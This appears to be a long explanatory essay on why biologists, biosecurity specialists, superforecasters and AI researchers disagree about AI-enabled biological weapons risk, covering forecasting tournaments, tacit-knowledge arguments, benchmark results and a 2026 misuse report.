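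The tournament did not test how discussion affects forecasts of the most extreme biological outcomes. The organisers feared that discussing how a pathogen might kill 10% of humanity or everyone would itself produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about these outcomes only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold while the specialists' rose slightly, so the gap widened. Williams found the same pattern among people who had answered both surveys, but only seven of the 14 specialists answered the second, so one or two people could shift their median a long way.

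### The first scores

Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172, including some on biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

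The rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Worried and calm forecasters get nearly the same scores on such questions. Under squared error, a common measure that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, a forecaster who gave 1% to an event that did not happen scores 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are almost perfect, though the first forecaster thought the event ten times as likely.

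The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with how worried they were about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores are so far no reason to prefer either group's view of biological catastrophe.

Progress in AI was an exception to the equal scores. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups underestimated progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Knowledge of a field seems to have helped most where the past was a poor basis for prediction, so superforecasters' low estimates of biological risk should be treated with caution if AI does change what attackers can do.

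### Nuclear waste and chemicals

Research on how training affects risk estimates began earlier in other fields. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers, mainly about nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented.

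The physicists and engineers, like the biologists of 2015, understood the technology in question and were less afraid of it than others were. But life scientists know more than most physicists about what radiation does to living tissue, so each field may have been judging the part of the problem it had studied.

A scientist's employer mattered too, whatever their field. Scientists at universities or in state or local government saw more danger than those working as business consultants or for federal organisations or private laboratories. Scientists may have adopted views common at their workplaces or chosen workplaces that suited their views, and a single survey cannot show which.

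A later study, *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006), separated what scientists believe from how cautious they want the rules to be. It asked scientists how small doses of radiation affect cancer risk. They chose between a threshold below which there is little effect, a risk proportional to the dose, and a risk that is disproportionately high at small doses. They then said which of these the government should assume when setting safety standards. The sample consisted of 872 people who worked at US national laboratories and 865 who belonged to a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry.

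The laboratory scientists and the Union's members differed in their beliefs but were about equally cautious. Among the laboratory scientists, 70% thought the threshold was the most likely answer, compared with 48% of the Union's members. Excluding people who did not know, 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the Union's members wanted standards stricter than their own beliefs implied, and under 1% of either group wanted looser ones.

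A scientist's field had a limited effect on this extra caution. Among scientists who believed in a threshold, life scientists had nearly twice the odds of moving all the way to the strictest assumption, but field made no clear difference to smaller shifts. Values, such as a preference for equality or for leaving technical decisions to experts, predicted caution better than field did. Age has no consistent effect either. Older scientists who believed in a threshold were less likely to add caution, but older participants in the 2015 bioweapons survey were more worried.

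Toxicologists can disagree widely despite having the same training. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Respondents were sharply divided on whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people, although their field depends on such studies. Those in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did.

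The industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general apply to humans, but they tended to be less confident when a test was said to show that a chemical caused cancer. Better knowledge of animal tests could explain either answer alone, but an employer's interest explains the two together much more easily.

Surveys in other countries found something similar. In Canada, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995) found in *Intuitive toxicology II* that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their affiliation, gender and general outlook on society. In the British study *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, toxicologists given summaries of the same animal experiments disagreed considerably about how toxic the chemicals were.

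### Six explanations

Specialists and generalists, or specialists from different fields, could differ in their estimates of biological risk for at least six reasons. Most surveys cannot distinguish between these reasons, but better-designed ones could.

| Possible reason | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| They use different reference classes | Give everyone the same list of past cases and see whether the gap closes |
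| Each knows only one link in the chain | Ask about each step separately and see whether people differ most on steps outside their field |
| They apply different burdens of proof | Ask for a best estimate, then for the figure a government should plan around |
| Worried people choose certain fields | Question people before they enter a field and again years later |
| They have professional interests | Compare people with the same training and different employers |
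| Experts forget how hard a skill was to learn | Have experts predict how beginners will do, then watch beginners try |

Forecasters who agree on the historical rate of epidemics can still disagree about how much the risk has changed, so reference classes explain less of the gap between specialists and superforecasters than one might expect. For natural epidemics that kill over 1% of humanity, teams in the 2022 tournament most often cited a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one by 2100 is 1 − 0.997⁷⁸, or about 21%. Both groups ended far below that, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for specialists, mostly because they expected modern medicine to help.

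Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, found a clear case of people judging single links. In the Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (2014), she writes that the NSABB looked only at the written details in the H5N1 manuscripts. Its members spoke to Fouchier and Kawaoka but did not visit their laboratories or interview their teams in depth, so they could not judge how much tacit knowledge the work had required. The intelligence analysts responsible for biological threats did not see the manuscripts, and the government involved them only after the board's first recommendation.

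Knowing only one part of the problem well can push an estimate either way. A virologist may think an attack is unlikely after watching skilled colleagues fail for months, while an analyst may think one is likely after reading about groups that wanted biological weapons. This would fit both the calm biologists of 2015 and the worried specialists of 2022. This explanation is probably the most useful of the six, because people can correct for the problem by combining what they know.

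Keim and Racaniello disagreed about the H5N1 papers because they applied different burdens of proof. Such differences should not affect a probability estimate, but the radiation study suggests that they might if a survey has only one question. About half of the scientists in that study wanted the rules to assume more danger than they themselves believed there was. An expert who expects officials to act on her answer could easily give a cautious figure instead of her best guess.

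The evidence for self-selection is strong in the 2022 tournament. Its organisers recruited through groups that work on existential risk and advertised on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement takes a particular interest in such threats. About 42% of all the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a reply to Williams's post, the organisers said they expected their biological specialists to be more worried about catastrophe than people at a typical global health security conference. Experts were also much more likely than superforecasters to drop out (51% against 19%), so those who finished were self-selected both in joining and in staying.

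Tournament participants who worried more about pathogens also tended to worry more about AI and nuclear war. Training in biology cannot explain someone's view of nuclear war, so part of the difference must come from something more general. One commenter suggested personality, reasoning that experts willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks with strangers would be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Nobody has tested this. Some specialists may also have chosen the field because they found the evidence alarming, so self-selection doesn't make their estimates wrong.

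Professional interest is harder to assess in biology than in toxicology because both sides have money and reputations at stake, as they did in the H5N1 dispute. A biological version of the toxicology study could test whether people trust the same kind of evidence less when it goes against their employer's interests.

If the last explanation is right, biologists overestimate what beginners can do because they have forgotten their own early failures. That alone should make them more worried about attacks, but in the 2015 survey they were less worried than others. Biologists may still forget their early failures, but if so, something else outweighed the effect. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before a laboratory trial of novices test this explanation more directly.

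### Choosing between experts

An official without scientific training has to decide whom to trust before all these tests are done. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a novice who cannot follow the technical arguments can still consider how well each side answers the other, how many other experts agree with each side, and the experts' credentials, track records, and any interests that might bias them.

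None of these criteria shows which side is right about biological catastrophe. Specialists and superforecasters heard each other's replies for four months and mostly kept their views. Counting the experts on each side helps little because, as Goldman pointed out, extra experts add weight only if they reached their views somewhat independently, and many of the tournament's experts came from the same movement. Credentials favour different people depending on whether the official values laboratory experience or study of the threat. Both sides have interests at stake. Goldman thought past success might be the novice's best evidence, but the two groups scored equally in the tournament, and their scores were unrelated to their views about the long run.

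In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne argues that experts who judge questions outside their own field should usually be much less confident than they are, because they often lack the other field's evidence and skills and may not notice what they are missing. He also recognises that some questions belong to several fields at once. One such question is how likely an AI-enabled epidemic is, so a virologist, an AI researcher and a terrorism analyst all go beyond their own expertise when they give an overall estimate.

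Superforecasters are judging outside their expertise on every part of the question. The case for trusting them is that skill with probabilities carries over from one subject to another. The tournament partly supports this, since they matched experts on short-run questions in the experts' own fields, and Clancy leans towards their estimates. But they did worse than experts on AI in the same tournament, and nobody has yet tested their skill on events decades away. Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* warns that specialists' values influence their judgments most when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Estimating the chance of an unprecedented epidemic takes them very close to those limits.

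Clancy used both groups' forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress is good for humanity if it also brings forward dangerous biotechnology. By his calculation, the specialists' forecasts imply about 140 times as much yearly extinction risk from such technology as the superforecasters' do. Faster science is worth the risk under the superforecasters' figures unless one places an extremely high value on the distant future, but under the specialists' figures the answer can change once the future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare.

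### How much training explains

Training weakly predicts estimates of biological risk, and the direction depends on the kind of training. In a 2015 survey, people with a background in biology tended to give lower estimates. In a 2022 survey, people who worked on biological threats tended to give higher ones, at least among participants recruited partly for their interest in human extinction. Neither survey can show that training caused the difference.

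Much more of the disagreement is between people in the same group. Suppose the estimates within each of the 2022 groups were as spread out as the answers Parry and colleagues later collected, in which the middle half covered a 200-fold range, and that they followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For an engineered pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity, a randomly chosen specialist would then give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups' estimates did not differ. For extinction, where the medians were a hundredfold apart, the figure would be about 80%.

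In the radiation study, which measured something comparable, scientists' field, age, gender, which of the two groups they belonged to, and a long list of values and political beliefs together explained less than a fifth of the variation in how much caution they added.

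## Why do biologists and AI researchers read the same evidence differently?

People's training explains only a little of the variation in their estimates, but it may affect what they notice in a result. In 2024 Anthropic asked eight people to do basic laboratory procedures, some with help from Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, which could reassure someone worried about AI. But even the people without Claude did surprisingly well. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many have suggested. The company admits that the group was very small and the tasks fairly basic, so the result is weak evidence for either reading.

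In the wider argument, too, people often accept the same facts but disagree about which part of the work is hardest, and about whether to judge AI by what someone could complete with it today or by how fast it is improving.

### Five years at Stepnogorsk

Biologists often make the tacit-knowledge argument from their own experience, but one of its most detailed versions comes from a social scientist, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies how weapons programmes worked. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she writes that people have predicted since the 1980s that some new technology would let untrained people make biological weapons, first with DNA synthesis and the gene-editing method CRISPR, and now with AI.

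Her main examples are Soviet. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon, and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce it. The plant received detailed protocols and samples, but production took five years. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of testing, and the result differed from the original. The staff producing the smallpox weapon also needed its designers to help in person.

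Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that someone could write down. Some of it is personal skill so habitual that the person who has it is unaware of it, and colleagues can learn it only by working alongside that person. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, because no member has all of it. Both kinds are hard to build in secret programmes, which usually start with little expertise and are organised to avoid detection. Vogel similarly complained that NSABB members had judged the H5N1 work from the written details.

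A language model's instructions are also written details. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained serious errors that a non-expert would miss. Even good advice needs adapting to the equipment and materials at hand. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to test it in the laboratory. She also objects that most assessments consider only the first stage of a weapon's development. Later stages need other skills, and biological agents in both the American and Soviet programmes sometimes failed partway through development.

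Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes the same problem at a single laboratory bench. She compares learning biology to learning plumbing or surgery, and says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to move a small amount of liquid correctly. Her example of failure is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with about $1 billion and a staff that included microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody.

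These cases show that money, documents and some scientific training were not enough. Soviet smallpox is a better guide to epidemics than anthrax, which rarely spreads between people.

### The documents or the visitors

Stepnogorsk first received documents, which left gaps that were filled only when people came later. Much of the argument about AI is about whether a language model is more like the documents or the people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it is more like the documents. Anthropic thinks an advanced model could be more like the people, because it can respond when something goes wrong, which a website cannot do, and may supply know-how that people otherwise get only from colleagues.

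Roger Brent, a molecular biologist, and Greg McKelvey go further in a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND (summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, 2026). They want analysts to stop presuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. They think such knowledge breaks down into separate abilities, and that a model may be able to put the guidance for each into words. They judge that the best models of late 2024 could already give meaningful help, and that many developers' safety assessments underestimate the risk because they rely on the presumption that tacit knowledge is required.

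Part of this disagreement is about the definition of tacit knowledge. If knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words, the category shrinks with each good explanation, and a language model by definition cannot convey what remains. Researchers can only learn how much of what novices lack is tacit in this sense by watching them work.

One of Olvera's readers, who had worked with DNA, thought she had exaggerated slightly. The reader wrote that basic coordination and first-year university knowledge are enough for most of the tasks she described, and blamed Aum's failure on "freakish incompetence". The reader's example of a more methodical attack was the 1984 food poisoning in Oregon, which is weak evidence about whether untrained people could manage much harder work.

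Other technologies may also replace skill. Anthropic points to standard laboratory kits and cheaper DNA synthesis. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND team is exploring how AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, could reduce the expertise needed. Olvera accepts that none of the difficulties she describes is permanent. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. For now, she writes, companies build automated laboratories for particular projects, and experts have to recalibrate them for each new project.

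### A little help with everything

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters whether AI helps with one stage of an attack or with all of them. As an invented example, suppose an attack takes ten steps and a determined novice has a 50% chance of completing each.

| What AI changes | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| One step becomes certain | 0.2% |
| Every step rises to 60% | 0.6% |
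| Every step rises to 80% | 11% |
| Nine steps rise to 80%, but the tenth has only a 1% chance | 0.13% |

If building a biological weapon takes ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, a tool that solves one step completely only doubles the overall chance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is therefore right to object when analysts study a single stage and infer a large danger. Her objection is weaker against a general assistant that helps slightly with every step, since raising each step's chance from 50% to 60% multiplies the overall chance by about six. But if even one step depends on a skill that no model can convey, help with the other nine achieves little.

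The number of people who attempt an attack also matters. David Manheim told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it. The few who do seldom have deep biological expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will give the missing ability to people he calls "malicious (but otherwise average)".

If 20 people a year tried, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded in a given year would be about 2%. If each had a 0.6% chance, it would be about 11%. A biologist could correctly say that almost every attempt would fail in both cases, and an AI researcher could correctly say that the danger had grown almost sixfold.

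### Today's chatbot or next year's

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* shows how far biosecurity experts disagreed with one another when chatbots were new. The interviews took place about a year before publication. One of the dozen experts called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" and dismissed the idea that language models increase access to dangerous biotechnology as "hyperbolic sci-fi stories". Another said that anything a model could tell you was already on Google. A third, who had heard for 20 years that each new technology would make everyone a potential bioterrorist, found the discussion "a little too alarmist".

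The worried experts had seen the same chatbots as the sceptics, and the two groups disagreed less about what the models could do then than about what would happen next. One worried expert conceded that the models answered some questions well and others terribly, but saw a clear trend and thought they might be highly skilled in a year. Another expected that work once thought to need decades might now take months or years. The expert who compared the models with Google admitted that the sceptics could easily turn out to be wrong.

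Some of the experts were also thinking of different systems. The one who dismissed ChatGPT was worried about specialised AI tools for biological design, because DNA suppliers' checks on orders might not keep up with them. This person could have answered a survey question about "AI" in general with either alarm or calm, depending on which system came to mind.

The comparison with Google was soon out of date. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading virologists to scoring well above them on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, even though the virologists were answering questions in their own specialities. Anthropic also found that people wrote better plans for a hypothetical attack with Claude than with the internet alone. The doubts about hands-on skill have held up better, because neither a test score nor a written plan shows that anyone could do the work.

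Official judgments changed with the models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the research in December 2024 and concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk. By April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI thought its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. These conclusions are compatible, because the review covered the systems of 2024 and OpenAI was describing where its newer models were heading.

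The two fields may also have learned from different mistakes. Biosecurity experts have seen predictions of bioterrorism fail, including the US commission's 2008 forecast. AI researchers have seen people underestimate AI, as both superforecasters and experts did in the 2022 tournament. Someone forecasting AI-enabled attacks has to consider both the failed bioterrorism predictions, which are a reason to lower the estimate, and the underestimates of AI, which are a reason to raise it.

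Survey questions can combine present and future risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Someone who considers today's models harmless could agree with that, so the 70% figure doesn't show how many of the experts think the risk has already grown.

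### Alarmed biologists and calm AI researchers

Many people do not fit the pattern of calm biologists and alarmed AI researchers. Brent, a biologist, wants to abandon the assumption that many other biologists find reassuring. Bettelheim and Owens also describe a 2026 warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and other universities that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments.

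The researchers who saw no immediate risk in 2024 included people from the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that developers' tests were weak evidence that amateurs could make a biological weapon, but still thought Anthropic's extra precautions were largely justified. Those views are consistent, because a company need not be sure of a danger before guarding against it. Anthropic had called the precautions provisional and said only that it could no longer confidently rule the danger out.

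*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, written by an anonymous biologist in 2026, instead places the burden of proof on those who want strict rules. The biologist argues that because all technology can be misused, they must show that AI is unusually dangerous. The biologist also argues that progress in biology depends on slow experiments, however intelligent a model is, and that AI is improving gradually enough for governments to respond as problems appear.

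The point about experiments is strong, and it applies to attackers as well as drug companies. Gradual progress is less reassuring, because Claude overtook the virologists within a year, while the US government has been revising its rules for gain-of-function research since 2014.

The biologist also distrusts the evidence because outsiders cannot inspect the company's biosecurity tests. The biologist instead examined a biology test that Anthropic had made available and found several apparent errors within an hour. One question asked about a human organ, but the data seemed to come from mice. Errors in this test don't show that the private ones are bad, as the biologist acknowledges. The complaint about secrecy is still reasonable. In 2012, most commentators similarly had to judge H5N1 manuscripts they had not read.

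Money could influence either side. An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the biologist's post, and Cohere and Mistral AI sell models that strict rules might affect. Jetelina, writing on Portside, wondered whether AI companies' warnings of doom were partly meant to impress investors before a stock market listing. But Anthropic says its own staff debate both the size of the biological risk and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

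### Five cases, several readings

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, gave biologists and AI researchers the same new evidence. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons but could also have had peaceful uses. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the cases. It did not say that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

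The company also checked 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded from the five cases that researchers linked to such states were regularly getting around its restrictions to use Claude for work with both peaceful and harmful applications. It did not consider the cases evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. Since technical questions seldom reveal a user's intent, Anthropic wants to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

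Two people who reviewed the report before its release saw it as stronger evidence of weapons work than the company did. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, as Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the CDC in 2025, considered it real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly trying to use AI to build harmful pathogens. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into weapons, but that gain-of-function research at a military institution was concerning.

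Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought even the military connection proved little. He told Gounder that the US military also studies infectious diseases that threaten its troops, and that all the pathogens in the report cause disease naturally somewhere. Users who hid their location might have been protecting a secret programme, or they might have wanted the best available tools for their research and careers. Another expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder anonymously that the cases could have involved legitimate scientists seeking help that their American and European colleagues already had.

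Jetelina and Claire Dillavou, both epidemiologists, described the people in these cases as "already trying to use AI to do harm", which Anthropic had not claimed. But they were less worried about what those people could do, because they thought AI had only sped up access to knowledge and that physical laboratory work would remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

The five cases are more informative about trained researchers than about novices, because the users were working scientists who already had skills a novice lacks. The cases therefore cannot settle the argument about tacit knowledge. Anthropic says Claude's help in such cases ranged from editing documents to speeding up the research itself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept this without changing her view of novices, since she expects experts to benefit more from AI's advice.

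Inglesby, a physician who had opposed the creation of transmissible H5N1 viruses in 2011, credited Anthropic with catching the cases and publishing them, but stressed that it had done so voluntarily. No US policy requires anyone to assess frontier models for biological risks to national security. His point did not depend on what the scientists intended. Gounder, also a physician, similarly noted that no law had required the company to build the filter that flagged some of the requests.

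Koblentz said that before calling any of this a weapons programme, he would need to look at the researcher's publications, the institution and its funding, and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. Outside experts cannot make those checks because Anthropic withheld the names.

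## What did experts and forecasters expect of language models in 2025?

Few of the biologists and AI researchers who argue about tacit knowledge have said how likely they think an epidemic is. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for numerical estimates. It published the results in July, in what it called the largest study yet of expert views on language models and biological weapons. The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve, with most respondents expecting it to need at least five more years to reach a level that it reached within months.

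### A fivefold increase

The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Most had a doctorate, and the most common fields were biology and medicine.

All participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios, in each of which language models had passed some test of ability by early 2026. In further questions, they supposed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and estimated how much various safeguards would help.

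| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| As things stood | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

An annual risk of 0.3% means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means about one every 67 years. Some of the other capabilities raised the experts' median by about as much as the troubleshooting test did, and the superforecasters' results were similar.

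The safeguards in the last row would require AI companies to stop users from using prompts to bypass models' restrictions, and governments to legally require DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Their 0.4% estimate assumes that both measures are in place, so it does not include the chance that companies or governments fail to adopt them.

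The experts' median risk estimate was slightly lower if half of all non-experts could make a live virus than if AI scored highly on a written test, even though the first would seem far more dangerous. The difference is small enough to be noise. Participants may also have taken a high score in early 2026 as a sign of how much further AI would advance by 2028, or of how much it could help people who already had laboratory skills.

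### Behind the medians

A median can change a lot even when most people keep their original estimates. Suppose three experts put the baseline risk at 0.01%, 0.3% and 2%. After hearing that AI has passed the test, the expert with the lowest estimate raises hers to 1.5% and the others keep theirs. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%.

The institute's chart of the results shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval shows how precisely a sample of 46 people estimates the median, not how much the experts disagreed, and a larger sample would shrink it even if they disagreed just as much. The late-2025 survey by Parry and colleagues had the same median of 0.3% for a slightly broader event, and the middle half of its answers covered a 200-fold range. Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters for low, middle and high estimates of the yearly deaths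 from lone-wolf attacks. The two groups also had similar medians, and both were very uncertain.

The study was too small to show much about how a participant's background affected their answers. Of the 46 experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 knew only biosecurity, and 8 knew only laboratory biology. If their answers were as spread out as those Parry and colleagues collected, the medians of the two smaller groups would differ by a factor of ten or more about 30% of the time by chance alone. The 2015 bioweapons survey suggested that people with a background in biology give lower estimates than their colleagues, but a sample this small could confirm that only if the effect were very large.

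The agreement between experts and superforecasters is more informative, because in the 2022 tournament the specialists in biological risk were much more worried than the superforecasters. The groups were probably closer in 2025 partly because they were asked about a smaller event, an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. In 2022 the gap was far wider for extinction than for an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity. The institute also recruited from university laboratories in 2025 and relied less on people already worried about human extinction. Even so, people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity are probably more worried than the average biologist.

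### Virologists at 22%

The troubleshooting test was the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It has 322 questions that combine text and images, according to the trade site eWeek. Ho and Berg explain that the questions are about solving problems in virology experiments, and that many deliberately draw on tacit knowledge. The test's writers also tried to choose questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Virologists who were allowed to search the internet averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

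The forum post *AI and biological risk* reports that OpenAI's language model o3 scored 43.8%. That was higher than the average virologist's score, but the condition in the survey concerned the best of five teams of virologists. The institute and SecureBio therefore measured how well top virologists did as a group, and found that o3 had matched them by April 2025.

That was about two months after the survey closed. The median participant had expected it after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper on the study. Most experts had expected the survey's capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the institute believes that models had probably reached another of them, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

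Some of this progress had already happened when the participants made their forecasts. eWeek reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was more accurate than most of the virologists. If so, AI had overtaken the typical specialist more than six months before the survey began, and only the best teams were still ahead. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, models from Google and Anthropic were also outperforming virologists by the winter of 2025–26.

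### Why both groups were late

The institute had chosen its experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, and its superforecasters for their record in geopolitics. A virologist's sense of how hard a question is for other virologists is a poor guide to how hard it is for a language model. Both groups also had little research to check their judgment against. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which appeared the month the survey opened, described studies of the subject as nascent and often speculative.

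The two groups' estimates of the risk may have been so similar partly because both made the same mistake about timing. Someone who put the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passed the test by early 2026, could not consistently have given AI more than a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. An AI researcher who accepted the 1.5% but gave AI a 90% chance of passing would have had to put the overall risk at 1.35% or higher, more than four times as high.

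People who work on AI have forecast its progress better than superforecasters have, but they too underestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI by more than the experts did on all four of the tests that the Forecasting Research Institute later scored. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, superforecasters gave a 7.2% chance to the score that models achieved, and the experts gave 25%.

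More recent forecasts show the same pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Todd (2026), compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

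Todd made the same kind of error, partly, he says, because of how he read the trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. He often forecast a rate between the old one and the new one, but the new one continued. He also failed to see that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months will expect 10% eighteen months later. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 32%.

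Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a related error in forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters who explained their reasoning had cited the test's difficulty rather than extending the existing trend. The same mistake would have been easy to make with the virology test, since a test on which specialists average 22% sounds like one that AI will not pass for years.

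The same Epoch AI review is also the best evidence against Todd's "almost everyone". For 2025, the median forecast was fairly close on two of the tests the review covered and about right on two others, one of which was FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On the forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. That was higher than most predictions, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Accuracy on the same test therefore depended heavily on which group was forecasting. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and several were his own.

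Adding AI researchers to the 2025 biology survey would probably have improved the timing forecasts, but not enough to make them good. In December 2024, the month that survey opened, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a different survey, which Todd describes. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

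Superforecasters did expect the fastest progress on one subject, forecasting itself. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' predictions with those of superforecasters. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The 2028 estimate now looks late, because several models were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

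People who know a skill well can still misjudge how soon AI will acquire it. Many participants in the virology survey had worked in laboratories, yet they expected AI to take years. Superforecasters may have seen more AI forecasts than biologists had seen AI attempts to troubleshoot an experiment. If that is the reason, a few hours with the latest model before a survey might improve biologists' estimates of timing more than another discussion with colleagues would.

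### What a high score proves

A forecaster can be wrong about a test score without being wrong about the danger. Ho and Berg think a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because tests almost always leave out complications that people meet in real work. They consider the virology test much more informative than the other two written tests that AI developers most often use. In one of those, models have to spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although an attacker could just look up the correct version. The other has many questions like those in a science quiz.

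Even the virology test does not measure physical skill or access to a laboratory, two of the things that sceptics consider most important. Ho and Berg think the objection about skill goes somewhat too far, because some tacit knowledge involves recognising what has gone wrong rather than using one's hands, and a model that does well on questions about it has removed at least part of the obstacle. They also note that many people already have laboratory access. A sceptic could answer that few of those people want to cause an epidemic, which no test of a language model can measure.

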